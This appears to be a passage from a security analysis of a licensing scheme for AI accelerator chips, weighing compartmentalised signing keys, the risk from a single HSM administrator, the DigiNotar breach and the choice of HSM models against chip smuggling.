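With 400 compartments of 10,000 chips, each licence-signing key covers only 500 smuggled chips. The most a thief can gain by stealing one key falls from 40,000 chip-days to 4,000. But there are ten times as many keys, so the average yearly loss doesn't change if each key is as well guarded as before. Theft of the firmware-signing key or the licence root would still affect every chip.

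The extra compartments make it harder for one buyer to assemble 10,000 working chips, but expiry has already made this difficult. With 40 compartments, the buyer needs two licence-signing keys from the same week. The chance of that in a year is about 0.15%, compared with about 6% if stolen keys keep working all year. The combined chance of losing the licence root or the firmware-signing key is 0.2%, and either would unlock 200,000 chips at once.

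At the earlier estimate of $1 million per compartment, the change would add $360 million a year. The regulator would also need 1,600 quarterly signing ceremonies instead of 160. It would do better to spend a small part of that money on second signatures for firmware and intermediates.

### One administrator for every HSM

Suppose the 40 licence services have separate HSMs, but one administrator can use them all. A thief who bribes that administrator can get licences for all 200,000 smuggled chips. If the thief gets only one week's keys, expiry limits the loss to 1.6 million chip-days. If the administrator helps for 90 days before anyone notices, the smugglers get about 18 million chip-days.

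The damage would be worse if the same person could also use the offline HSMs that hold the intermediates. In one visit, they could then obtain a year of licences for every compartment, or about 73 million chip-days. The regulator should therefore keep the people who run the online services away from the intermediates, even if it can't afford a separate team for each compartment.

DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority that collapsed in 2011, had a similar weakness. All its certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, and a single username and password gave access to all of them. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* quotes the investigators' early findings, which say the password was also weak. Eskom's vending system also issued tokens from a central server, so an insider there may have been able to reach many supply groups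 without stealing each group's key.

Requiring more signatures doesn't help if the keys are in the same place. Uptane advises that a single key is enough for each online role in its Director repository, because an attacker who takes over the server can use every key on it.

Using different HSM models would protect against a flaw in one of them, but not against a dishonest administrator who can use them all. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a NIST control that calls for diverse technologies for this reason, and a warning that diversity adds complexity and can lead to mistakes. Two models, each used in 20 compartments, would be a reasonable compromise. A flaw in one would expose half the fleet, and staff would need to learn only two kinds of equipment.
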